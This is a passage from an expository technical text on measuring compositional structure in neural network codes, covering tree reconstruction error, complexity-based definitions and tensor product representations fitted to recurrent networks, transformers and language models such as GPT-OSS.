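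A part vector has no meaning on its own, because we could add any vector to both colour vectors and subtract it from both shape vectors without changing any rebuilt code. Only differences between two colours or two shapes, such as blue minus red, are fixed.

The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The squared distances of the four codes from their average, (2, 1.25), add up to 10.75. The additive model therefore explains 1 − 0.25/10.75, or 97.7%, of the variance.

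That sounds like strong evidence, but the model had a lot of freedom. Apart from their average, four numbers can vary in three independent ways, and the additive model can match two of them (the effect of colour and the effect of shape). It would therefore explain about two thirds of the variance of four random codes. With m values of one attribute and n of the other, the expected share for random codes is

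(m + n − 2) / (mn − 1).

For Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates, that is 18/99, or about 18%. The same explained variance is much better evidence in a large table than in a small one.

A fairer test is to leave out one combination and predict its code from the other three. For the blue square, the additive prediction is (1, 2) + (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (3, 2). The real code is (3, 3), so the error is 1, four times the error from fitting all four codes. Leaving out any of the other codes also gives an error of 1. Across all four cases, the total squared error is about a fifth of what we would get by guessing the average of the remaining three codes. For random codes, additive prediction has about three times the squared error of that guess.

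The analyst has to hold out whole combinations. If a dataset has fifty sentences about blue squares and a random split puts some of them on each side, a lookup table with one entry per combination will pass the test. Each part of a held-out combination must also appear in another combination in the training data, or its vector can't be estimated.

The choice of distance also affects the scores of individual inputs. If we minimize the plain distance instead of its square, the smallest possible average in the example is still 0.25. But a fit that misses one code by 1 and matches the other three exactly is now just as good as one that misses all four by 0.25. An analyst who wants to know which inputs are exceptions should check that different distances identify the same ones.

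### Choosing the composition function

When every input has its own label, an unrestricted composition function can always bring TRE to zero by listing the code for each label, but such a list has no codes for new combinations. A large neural network trained as the composition function can come close to memorizing the codes in this way, which is another reason to score the fit on combinations left out of training.

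A function that is too simple causes the opposite problem, because a code can be compositional in a way that addition can't express. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) hand-wrote several rules for turning a colour and a shape into a short message. Some of the rules used negation or depended on word order. Six other measures gave most of these messages low scores. TRE gave them all high scores when the composition function was Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors of the parts and the matrices A and B are fitted to the data.

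*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) compared several composition functions for language models on 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text. Liu and Neubig took the model's own codes for the two halves of each phrase and fitted the function that combines them, whereas Andreas fitted vectors for the parts. The candidates included addition, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant vector (an affine function) and a small neural network. On phrases left out of the fit, the affine function usually did best for BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. It has only two weights and one constant vector, so it can't have memorized the phrases. In BERT, the right half of a phrase had a weight of 20 and the left half 12. Multiplying the two codes coordinate by coordinate worked so badly that Liu and Neubig dropped it.

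Addition also did well at combining pieces of words. Language models can read some words either whole or in two pieces, such as "limit" or "li" and "mit". Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the codes of the pieces and used 2,745 words to fit a rotation from these sums to the codes of the whole words. For another 687 words, they checked whether the rotated sum was closer to the right word's code than to any other word's. Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in all six models they tested.

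The sums matched the right words well at most layers in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but in two Llama models they matched only moderately, and only at the embedding layer. Llama's middle layers did much better when the model read the two pieces together. This is weaker evidence for addition, because the code of the second piece can then already contain the whole word. Some of the matches may also come from spelling, since "Li" and "mit" have no meanings to combine, although words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", matched better than words without them.

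Some researchers combine results from several functions instead of choosing one. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), for instance, averages the error over linear, bilinear and neural-network functions. The average is less sensitive to one bad choice but harder to interpret, because a perfectly additive code and one that only a neural network can fit may get similar scores.

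### Codes that barely differ

Like the all-zero code, any other constant code has a TRE of zero under addition, because each part of a two-part input can be assigned half of the vector. A low TRE limits how far apart the codes of similar inputs can be, but it doesn't require codes to differ at all. In Andreas's experiments with communicating networks, many of the "languages" with low TRE used the same message for every input.

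Weaker versions of the problem are more common. Dividing all the codes by ten also divides the ordinary distance by ten, although the structure is the same. Explained variance corrects for this, and it is undefined for a constant code, which is at least a warning. Cosine distance ignores the codes' length, but a large component shared by all the codes still affects it. It also breaks Andreas's condition that only identical codes have a distance of zero.

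In Liu and Neubig's tests, nearly every composition function got a high cosine similarity because the codes of language models tend to point in similar directions. They corrected for this by dividing the distance from each predicted code to the correct phrase's code by its distance to the code of a randomly chosen phrase. A ratio near 1 means that the prediction is no closer to the correct phrase than to the random one. The affine function still did best in most cases.

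### Training and human judgement

In 2019, Andreas used TRE to test whether compression during training makes a network's codes compositional. According to the information bottleneck theory of Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky, a network first reduces its errors and then compresses its codes, throwing away information that the task doesn't need.

The network saw two images that shared a visual concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third image fitted the concept. Andreas analysed the vector the network formed from the two examples. The parts were attributes such as the digit, its colour and the background colour. The composition function was addition, and the distance was cosine distance. Andreas measured compression by mutual information, the number of bits of information a code carries about the input.

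TRE and mutual information were both low at first, rose together, and later fell together. Their correlation over ten training runs was 0.70, and it was 0.71 after mutual information peaked. This fits the idea that compression produces compositional codes. But codes that became harder to tell apart would also lower both numbers, since a constant code has zero mutual information and zero TRE. The networks reached 75.2% accuracy on new examples, so their codes hadn't collapsed completely. Recalculating TRE with shuffled attribute labels would have shown how much of the fall was unrelated to the attributes.

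Andreas also compared TRE with an existing dataset of people's ratings of how far the meaning of a two-word compound follows from its words. "Graduate student" was near the top of the scale and "gravy train" near the bottom. Andreas trained vectors for words and word pairs on 250 million words of news text, then calculated each compound's TRE using addition as the composition function. Compounds with higher ratings tended to have lower TRE, with a rank correlation of −0.34. Those with the lowest TRE included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

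The correlation has the expected sign but is weak, and word frequency may account for some of it. Liu and Neubig point out that in datasets such as the one Andreas used, common compounds tend to get higher ratings. They built a dataset that matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, and had three people rate 1,001 phrases. The errors of their affine function mostly did not correlate with these ratings. They also used different networks from Andreas, so frequency may not be the only reason for the difference. But a low reconstruction error is not a reliable sign that a phrase's meaning is compositional.

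### Predicting unseen combinations of concepts

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined an additive fit with held-out combinations and a shuffled baseline. Their sentences were 2,458 lines of dialogue, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark had labels for location, theatre name and genre.

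They first used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the code's coordinates that rise and fall together. The correlations were well above those for shuffled labels, so the concepts had some linear relationship to the codes. Then they tested additive prediction:

1. Average the codes of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gives 90 averages.
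2. Leave out one combination and fit a vector for each concept to the other 89.
3. Add up the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination, and compare the sum with the real average.
4. Repeat for every combination, and then for 100 random shufflings of the labels.

An additive model with 47 concept vectors, fitted to 90 averages and scored on those same averages, could explain up to about half the variance of random codes. Scoring it on combinations left out of the fitting removes this advantage.

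The table gives results for SBERT (a small transformer for comparing sentences), an embedding model from OpenAI, and Llama 2. Hits@5 is the share of combinations whose real average was among the five closest to the prediction. The "normalized" column shows how far the cosine is along the range from the shuffled baseline to a perfect 1.

| Network | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Normalized | Hits@5 | Hits@5, shuffled |
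|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

All three networks did far better than their baselines. Llama 2 has the highest normalized cosine but the lowest Hits@5, so which network is the most additive depends on the score. Llama 2's raw cosine of 0.94 is mostly due to a component that all its codes share, since shuffled labels give 0.82.

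Guo and colleagues also tracked these scores across the layers of SBERT. They report that additivity increases up to layer 4 or 5, then drops abruptly at the last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, and the normalized score drops less, from 0.66 to 0.56.

Hits@5 was 0.59 at layer 0, before any attention, rose to 0.66 at layer 4 and returned to 0.59 at the final layer. The code at layer 0 is an average of word vectors, so it is additive in the words almost by construction. Sentences that share a concept often share words as well, and these shared words may account for most of the network's success at this test.

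The results during training point the same way. Guo and colleagues tested copies of BERT saved at different stages:

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Normalized | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
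| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The untrained network has the highest cosine, but its codes are nearly identical, so shuffled labels give an equally high cosine. Guo and colleagues conclude that compositionality steadily increases with training, but the normalized cosine jumps in the first 20,000 steps and changes little after that. Hits@5 is already 0.44 before training, against about 0.04 for shuffled labels, and is no higher after a million steps. Even a random network's codes preserve which words were in the sentence, which is apparently enough to identify many combinations.

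The other two kinds of data gave very different results. Guo and colleagues divided 6,040 users of a film-rating site into 14 groups by gender and age, then averaged the users' vectors within each group. Additive prediction of a missing group reached a cosine of 0.97 and ranked the right group first 94% of the time. But each average covers about 430 people, so nearly all individual differences cancel out. They also tried to predict the word2vec vectors of words such as "weightily" from a root and its suffixes. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The cosine was only 0.44, better than any of the shuffled versions but far from a good reconstruction.

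### Letting compression choose the parts

In all these tests, the analyst supplies the parts and decides which composition functions to allow. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that allows any parts and any function but penalizes complicated ones.

This measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Z) of an object Z is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Here Z is a table with one code in each row. If all the rows are the same, a short program can print the first one repeatedly, but if they are random, the program has to contain the whole table. K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z given W as input.

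Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional code describes each row with a "sentence", a sequence of discrete symbols, and then translates the sentences into vectors. The symbols aren't words of English but whatever makes the program as short as possible. The program has four components:

- K(p) is the cost of the language, a probability distribution p over possible sentences.
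- K(W|p) is the cost of the sentences W themselves. A sentence with probability p(w) takes −log₂ p(w) bits, so common sentences are cheap.
- K(f) is the cost of the function f that translates sentences into vectors. It covers both the part vectors and the composition function of TRE.
- K(Z|W, f) is the cost of correcting the translated vectors until they match the real codes exactly. It plays the same role as the error in TRE.

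Compositionality is the cost of the whole program divided by the cost of the last two components:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)]

The ratio is high when the sentences contain a lot of information and a simple function turns them into accurate codes. Its minimum is about 1. A constant code scores close to 1 because one word can describe every row, so the sentences add almost nothing to the numerator.

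A lookup code also scores low, because f has to list a vector for every sentence. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of M words, the list can have V^M entries, whereas a function that gives each word its own vector needs only V. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that compositional one-to-one mappings from attributes to codes have a much lower upper bound on their complexity than typical arbitrary ones.

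To test whether the definition agrees with intuition, Elmoznino and colleagues generated codes with programs they wrote, so they could count the bits in each component. In the basic version, sentences had 16 words from a vocabulary of ten, and codes had 64 coordinates. Each word filled four coordinates with its own vector, so f was a table of 40 numbers. When each pair of neighbouring words had its own vector instead, the table grew to 800 numbers and compositionality fell.

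Compositionality rose when longer sentences described codes of the same size. It fell when the word vectors grew longer, because the extra detail was in the words rather than in how they were combined. It rose and then fell as the vocabulary grew, since a language with only one word can't express anything, and words don't need to be combined when there is a separate one for everything. In another set of tests, where a grammar determined how the words combined, compositionality fell as the number of rules increased.

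These calculations assume that the program that generated the codes is also the shortest one, which isn't always true. If every block of four words has its own vector, the table contains 160,000 numbers, but the 1,000 codes it generates contain only 64,000, so it would be shorter to list the codes. Compositionality would probably still fall as the blocks get longer, but the exact values in such cases are wrong.

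Nobody can calculate C(Z) exactly for codes from a real network. To show that a program is the shortest one that outputs Z, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time before producing an output and others run forever, and no general method can tell which are which. The length of any program that outputs Z is an upper bound on K(Z). But C(Z) is a ratio, and dividing one upper bound by another can give a result that is too high or too low.

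The analyst also has to round the codes, because a program can't output a number with infinitely many digits. If the later digits are noise, keeping more of them adds the same number of bits to the top and bottom of the ratio and pulls it towards 1.

Elmoznino and colleagues suggest estimating C(Z) with a neural network that translates codes into discrete sentences and back, but they did not try it. They tested a simpler version in which the analyst supplies the sentences, so only the number of bits needed to get from sentences to codes has to be estimated. They estimate it with prequential coding. They train a network on a few pairs of sentences and codes, count the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next few pairs, add those pairs to the training data, and repeat. If the relationship between sentences and codes is simple, the network learns it from a few examples and the total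 number of bits stays small. In effect, this is a series of held-out tests with growing amounts of training data. Liu and Neubig used a similar idea when they compared composition functions on training sets of different sizes.

Elmoznino and colleagues used this method to compare image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They found that the five languages were about equally compositional, with Japanese slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about the languages because the non-English captions were machine translations of the English ones, and the codes came from a multilingual network trained to give translations of a sentence similar vectors. The comparison also assumes that all five languages are equally expressive.

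A follow-up paper, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a new definition for objects such as strings and images. It counts the extra bits needed to get from the best compressed descriptions of an object's parts to that of the whole. Suppose two computer programs each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function wouldn't shorten either program on its own, but it would shorten the two together, so the function is structure that appears only when the parts are combined.

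This quantity is also impossible to compute exactly, so the experiments used simple grammars in place of the ideal descriptions. The analyst still has to decide how to divide the object into parts. The paper conjectures that the right division is the one that reveals the most new structure in total, but leaves the question open.

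## Testing whether codes record which element is in which position

An additive code gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. To handle such sentences correctly, a network must bind each element (the filler) to its position (the role), which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. Here "cats" and "dogs" are fillers, and the two sentences differ in which one has the role of subject and which has the role of object.

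### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation (TPR) as a solution. Every filler has a vector, and so does every role. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each coordinate of the filler's vector by each coordinate of the role's vector. The products form a grid with one row per filler coordinate and one column per role coordinate. This grid is the tensor product of the two vectors, f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the grids for all its pairs:

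f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Suppose "cats" has the vector (1, 0), "dogs" has (0, 1), the subject role has (1, 1) and the object role has (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it would add the same grid to both sentences.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
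| cats ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two sentences now have different codes, although they use the same four vectors.

We can also recover a role's filler from the grid, which is called unbinding. To find the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when we multiply its coordinates by those of the subject role and add the products, and 0 when we do the same with the object role. The vector (½, ½) works, because ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. Applying it in the same way to each row of the first sentence's grid gives ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0, or (1, 0), which is "cats". For the second sentence it gives (0, 1), which is "dogs". The vector (½, −½) recovers the object in the same way.

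Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most two vectors with two coordinates can be independent, so a third role for the verb would need longer role vectors. If the subject and object roles had the same vector, say (1, 1), both sentences would be encoded as the same grid of four ones, and the code would lose the word order. A TPR with only one role is therefore a bag of words, which records which words are present but not where they are.

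The codes in a real network are vectors rather than grids, and their coordinates are unlikely to match the individual products. Analysts therefore write the grid as one long vector, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

This linear transformation can stretch, rotate or resize the grid, but it is the same for every input. The formula is equivalent to giving each role its own matrix, multiplying the vector of whatever fills the role by that matrix, and adding the results to get the code. The composition function Aθ + Bθ′ from the previous section is a TPR with two roles.

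Because unbinding is linear, a linear probe for the subject of a sentence can be understood as an unbinding vector. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted TPRs to the codes of several networks and calculated probes directly from the fitted vectors. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. A TPR would therefore explain why linear probes work, but linear probes also work on the lookup code, so their success alone is weak evidence for a TPR.

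### Fitting a TPR to a network

To find out whether a network's codes have this form, McCoy and colleagues use a method named DISCOVER (for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"):

1. Collect the codes that the network's encoder produces for many inputs.
2. Decide what the fillers are and choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions the codes distinguish.
3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b by gradient descent, so that the TPR for each input is as close as possible to the real code.
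4. For new inputs, give the fitted code to the network's own decoder in place of the real one, with no further training.
5. Count how often the decoder produces the entire correct output.

The first three steps amount to tree reconstruction error with a TPR as the composition function. The last two test behaviour instead of measuring the distance between codes, so they don't require a threshold for acceptable error. The two measures can differ. When Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, the average R² was 0.94, but the decoders gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The 6% of the variance that the TPRs didn't capture evidently had almost no effect on the output.

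For lists, the natural fillers are the letters, but several choices of roles are reasonable. The table shows how five role schemes label the list Q M Z C. The last column gives the number of roles each scheme needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
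| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | #\_M | Q\_Z | M\_C | Z\_# | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A letter's bidirectional role is the number of letters on each side of it, so M's role is one letter to the left and two to the right. A Wickelrole, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, consists of the neighbouring letters, with # for the edge of the list.

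McCoy and colleagues tried all five schemes on the ten list-reversing networks described in the first section. Bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of at least 99.98% for every network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did badly. This makes sense because reversal always puts the last letter of the input first, whereas where the second letter goes depends on the length of the list. The bag of words also failed, as expected for a task that depends on order.

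The failure of left-to-right roles shows that a TPR doesn't fit just any code. Each role scheme imposes strict conditions. With left-to-right roles, for example, the codes for four lists must satisfy

code(2 1 7) − code(3 1 0) + code(3 5 0) = code(2 5 7),

because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. Zhang and McCoy checked many equations of this kind in their recurrent networks. In 99.2% of cases, the code of the correct list was closer to the calculated vector than that of any other list in the comparison.

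### Which positions a network records

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the method and showed that the best role scheme depends on the task. They trained recurrent networks to copy, reverse or sort lists of digits, or to interleave them by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives the share of lists for which the decoder produced the correct output from the fitted code. The tree scheme identifies each digit by its place in a branching structure built over the list.

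| Role scheme | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Right-to-left | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Bidirectional | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wickelroles | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Tree | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Bag of words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Sorting is the only one of these tasks where the original order doesn't matter, and the only one where a bag of words works. The networks seem to record order only when the task requires it.

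How well each scheme fitted also depended on the network's architecture. Only the tree scheme fitted the codes of networks that processed the digits as a tree well. When the researchers combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. No scheme fitted the codes of networks that read and wrote in both directions at once, though these networks were also worse at the task, copying only 83% of lists correctly.

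Results for real sentences were much weaker. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to four networks that turned each sentence into a single vector. On most tests, a bag of words, which ignores word order, did nearly as well as any other scheme. One of the networks, InferSent, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained classifiers on its codes for three other tasks, then gave the classifiers the fitted codes instead. The classifiers' answers stayed the same 77% of the time with a bag of words and 79% with the best scheme. The researchers suggested that the four networks' training tasks rarely depended on word order, so the networks could mostly do them without encoding it.

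### Learning the roles

In all these experiments, the analyst supplies the role scheme. A poor fit might mean that the code isn't a TPR, or only that the analyst didn't try the right roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by training a second network to choose the roles. This network reads the input one word at a time and gives each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, which it learns together with the filler vectors. A penalty pushes it towards a single role per word.

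The researchers tested this method on SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump. Their recurrent network translated 98.47% of new commands correctly. When it used the fitted codes, its accuracy was only 44% with the best of six hand-made role schemes, but 94.83% with the learned roles. When they kept only the highest-weighted role for each word and fitted a new TPR with these roles, the accuracy was 92.44%.

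They could also explain most of the learned roles. The network used role 30 only for the word "and", and role 17 only in commands containing "after". In those commands, role 8 marked the last word of the part before "after", and role 46 marked the last word of the part that followed it. These last words matter because they can be "twice" or "thrice". The researchers used such patterns to write rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of test commands.

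So the failure of several plausible schemes doesn't rule out a TPR. But learned roles make a good fit easier, because a word's role can depend on the rest of the command. Some of the combining of words may then happen when the roles are chosen, before any filler is bound to its role vector. The written rules partly address this concern by showing that the choice of roles is systematic. On the four sentence networks, learned roles usually reduced the error, but Soulos and colleagues still found no evidence of compositional structure.

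### Four architectures and three list tasks

The 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues covered more architectures. They trained networks to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters, using four designs: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer's decoder can use a separate vector for each letter, so no vector has to hold more than one letter and its position. The bottleneck version's decoder receives only the vector at the first position, which must therefore represent the whole list.

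They fitted a TPR to each network under each of five role schemes. With ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of design and task, this made 600 TPRs. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the bottleneck transformer on reversal, at 0.973.

The number of roles alone doesn't explain the scores. A larger set of roles gives the TPR more numbers to adjust, which could improve the fit whatever the structure of the code, but Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every case, even though there are 729 Wickelroles and only 21 bidirectional roles. Wickelroles can't tell a few lists apart, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A, but such lists are too rare to account for most of the difference. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are equal in number but often had very different scores.

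Identifying exactly which roles a network uses is harder. If a network records only how far each letter is from the left, a bidirectional TPR can still fit its codes perfectly by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-hand count. A good bidirectional fit therefore doesn't show that the network tracks both ends of the list. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an analyst could simplify a successful TPR step by step until its accuracy fell. They didn't do so because they claim only that some TPR fits. Comparing the schemes gives part of the answer. Neither one-directional scheme was enough for most of the interleaving networks, so the codes of those networks probably do depend on both ends.

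### Full stops in seven language models

For language models, McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to the vector at the full stop, the first point at which a model has processed every word. They did this at five layers in each of seven open-weight models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS.

These models have no decoder that turns the full stop's vector back into a sentence, so the researchers trained one for each model and layer. From the real codes, the decoders reconstructed every simple sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" without a mistake. They typically got more than 85% of word lists and more than half of complex sentences exactly right. The researchers then replaced the real codes with fitted ones:

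- For simple sentences, a TPR with three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy.
- For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real codes. A scheme that identified each noun by the one before it did much worse, despite having 301 roles instead of 12.
- For complex sentences, bidirectional roles clearly beat syntactic roles, which describe a word by its grammatical relations, such as "adjective of the subject of the main clause".

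The last result was unexpected, because other researchers have found a lot of grammatical information in language models. It arose possibly because the decoders had to write the words in their original order, which would favour a code based on order. The researchers therefore trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure, but bidirectional roles still did best. The researchers concluded that the full stop mainly records the sequence of words, and that the decoder derives the grammar from that sequence. This is feasible here because they generated the sentences from a small grammar and parsed them with fixed rules.

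The idealized codes in the first section were fitted codes of this kind for complex sentences. They decoded better than GPT-OSS's real codes (0.96 against 0.71), and the fitting procedure helps to explain why. A TPR must use the same vector for a word in a given role in every sentence, so it reproduces what is consistent across sentences and leaves out what is peculiar to one. If the decoder relies on the consistent part, the rest acts as noise, and removing it helps. The idealized codes also had the advantage of starting from the correct words and positions, and the two accuracies don't show how much each factor contributes.

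A decoder can work well even when much of the code has some other structure. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 possible subjects and objects and five verbs. R² was above 0.90 for three models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for the full stops of three language models they report only that it was above 0.60. Even 0.60 is far above chance, since a TPR with 159 word–role pairs would explain only about 0.5% of the variance in random codes for the nearly 30,000 possible sentences. But the TPR could still leave a substantial part of the code unexplained.

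### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The full-stop experiments tested whether newly trained decoders could use the structure, so they don't show that the language models use it themselves. McCoy and colleagues therefore asked GPT-OSS to do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and turn sentences into the passive, the present tense or questions. They fitted a TPR for each of its 25 layers. At every layer, they replaced the vectors of all tokens that varied between problems with the fitted codes, and left only the vectors of the fixed instructions and examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then had to answer from the fitted codes.

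They compared schemes in which each vector holds only its own token with schemes in which it also holds all the earlier ones. In the most successful scheme, each role combined the position of the token being recorded with the position of the token whose vector records it. For instance, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the verb". The positions were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list x" for the programs.

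This scheme did best on all six tasks. Replacing GPT-OSS's own codes with the fitted ones changed its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own codes, GPT-OSS had an accuracy of 0.76 on syllogisms and at least 0.94 on the other tasks.

The winning scheme also had more roles than any other on five of the six tasks. For the Python programs it had 3,771, compared with 1,329 for bidirectional roles that covered all the earlier tokens. But it won with fewer roles on syllogisms, and on the programs a smaller scheme with only 99 task-specific roles slightly outperformed the 1,329 bidirectional roles. On the three sentence tasks, the bidirectional scheme was nearly as good as the task-specific one, so the accuracy of the fitted codes is weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions on those tasks. Editing single filler–role pairs, which the next section covers,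 gives better evidence.

### Pairs left out of the fit

Even a perfect fit may not show that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. Suppose each filler has a different one-hot vector, and so does each role. The tensor product of a filler and a role then has a single 1, in a cell unique to that pair, and W can assign any vector to that cell. The TPR is now a list with a separate entry for each pair, so it would fit equally well if the network stored "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" as unrelated vectors.

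To distinguish these possibilities, McCoy and colleagues left certain letter-position pairs out of the data used to fit the TPR. For example, this data included no list with C in third place, though it included C elsewhere and other letters in third place. They then tested the TPR on lists that contained the omitted pairs. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the vectors for C and for third place should be enough to construct the code for the missing pair. The network itself was trained on all these pairs, so this tests how its codes are built rather than whether it can handle new combinations.

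The researchers compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fitted TPR has never encountered A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. Even without systematic binding, it might place M, Q and W correctly and record that A, C and D are also present. A decoder would then have three letters for three empty places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n missing pairs, the baseline is 1/n!:

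| Missing pairs | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

Only lists with several missing pairs provide evidence, because when just one pair is missing, the last letter can go in only one position.

The researchers first tried the test on two networks whose structure they knew. One network's encoder was a TPR with random vectors, and the other's gave each pair its own random vector. Both networks copied lists almost perfectly, and fitted TPRs did well on both when no pairs were missing. When pairs were missing, the fitted TPRs still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second, so the test can detect a difference that an ordinary fit misses.

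On trained networks, the fitted TPRs did far better than the baseline in nearly every case, including 11 of the 12 combinations of list task and architecture, the full stops in all seven language models (except at the first layer of some), and five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. Some of the list results varied a lot between repetitions.

Some of these results depended on an additional penalty that encourages the TPR to use fewer coordinates in its filler and role vectors, which leaves less room for a separate entry for each pair. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty on one set of missing pairs and tested the result on others. The feedforward and ordinary transformer list networks and GPT-OSS's three sentence tasks didn't need the penalty, since their fits already had an accuracy of about 1.00 with two missing pairs. But in trials on the full stops of three language models, the accuracy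 with five missing pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. Failure without the penalty would therefore have been weak evidence that those codes lack systematic binding.

One exception was the ordinary transformer that interleaved lists. It passed on the missing pairs used to choose the penalty, but its average on the others was not clearly above the baseline. The other exception was GPT-OSS on arithmetic. On the pairs used to choose the penalty, its accuracy with two pairs missing was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5, while accuracy on the other five tasks was at least 0.94. Arithmetic has only ten digits as fillers, and the researchers left out three at each position, so there may have been too little data to learn how digits and positions combine. Alternatively, GPT-OSS may represent numbers differently depending on their position in the expression. McCoy and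 colleagues point out that noise could also cause such failures, and their results don't establish the cause.

### Other ways to bind

Success on missing pairs shows that a network combines fillers and roles systematically, but it doesn't identify the operation that combines them. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the tensor product, mostly to keep the codes from growing. In holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, a filler (f₁, f₂) and a role (r₁, r₂) combine into

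(f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁).

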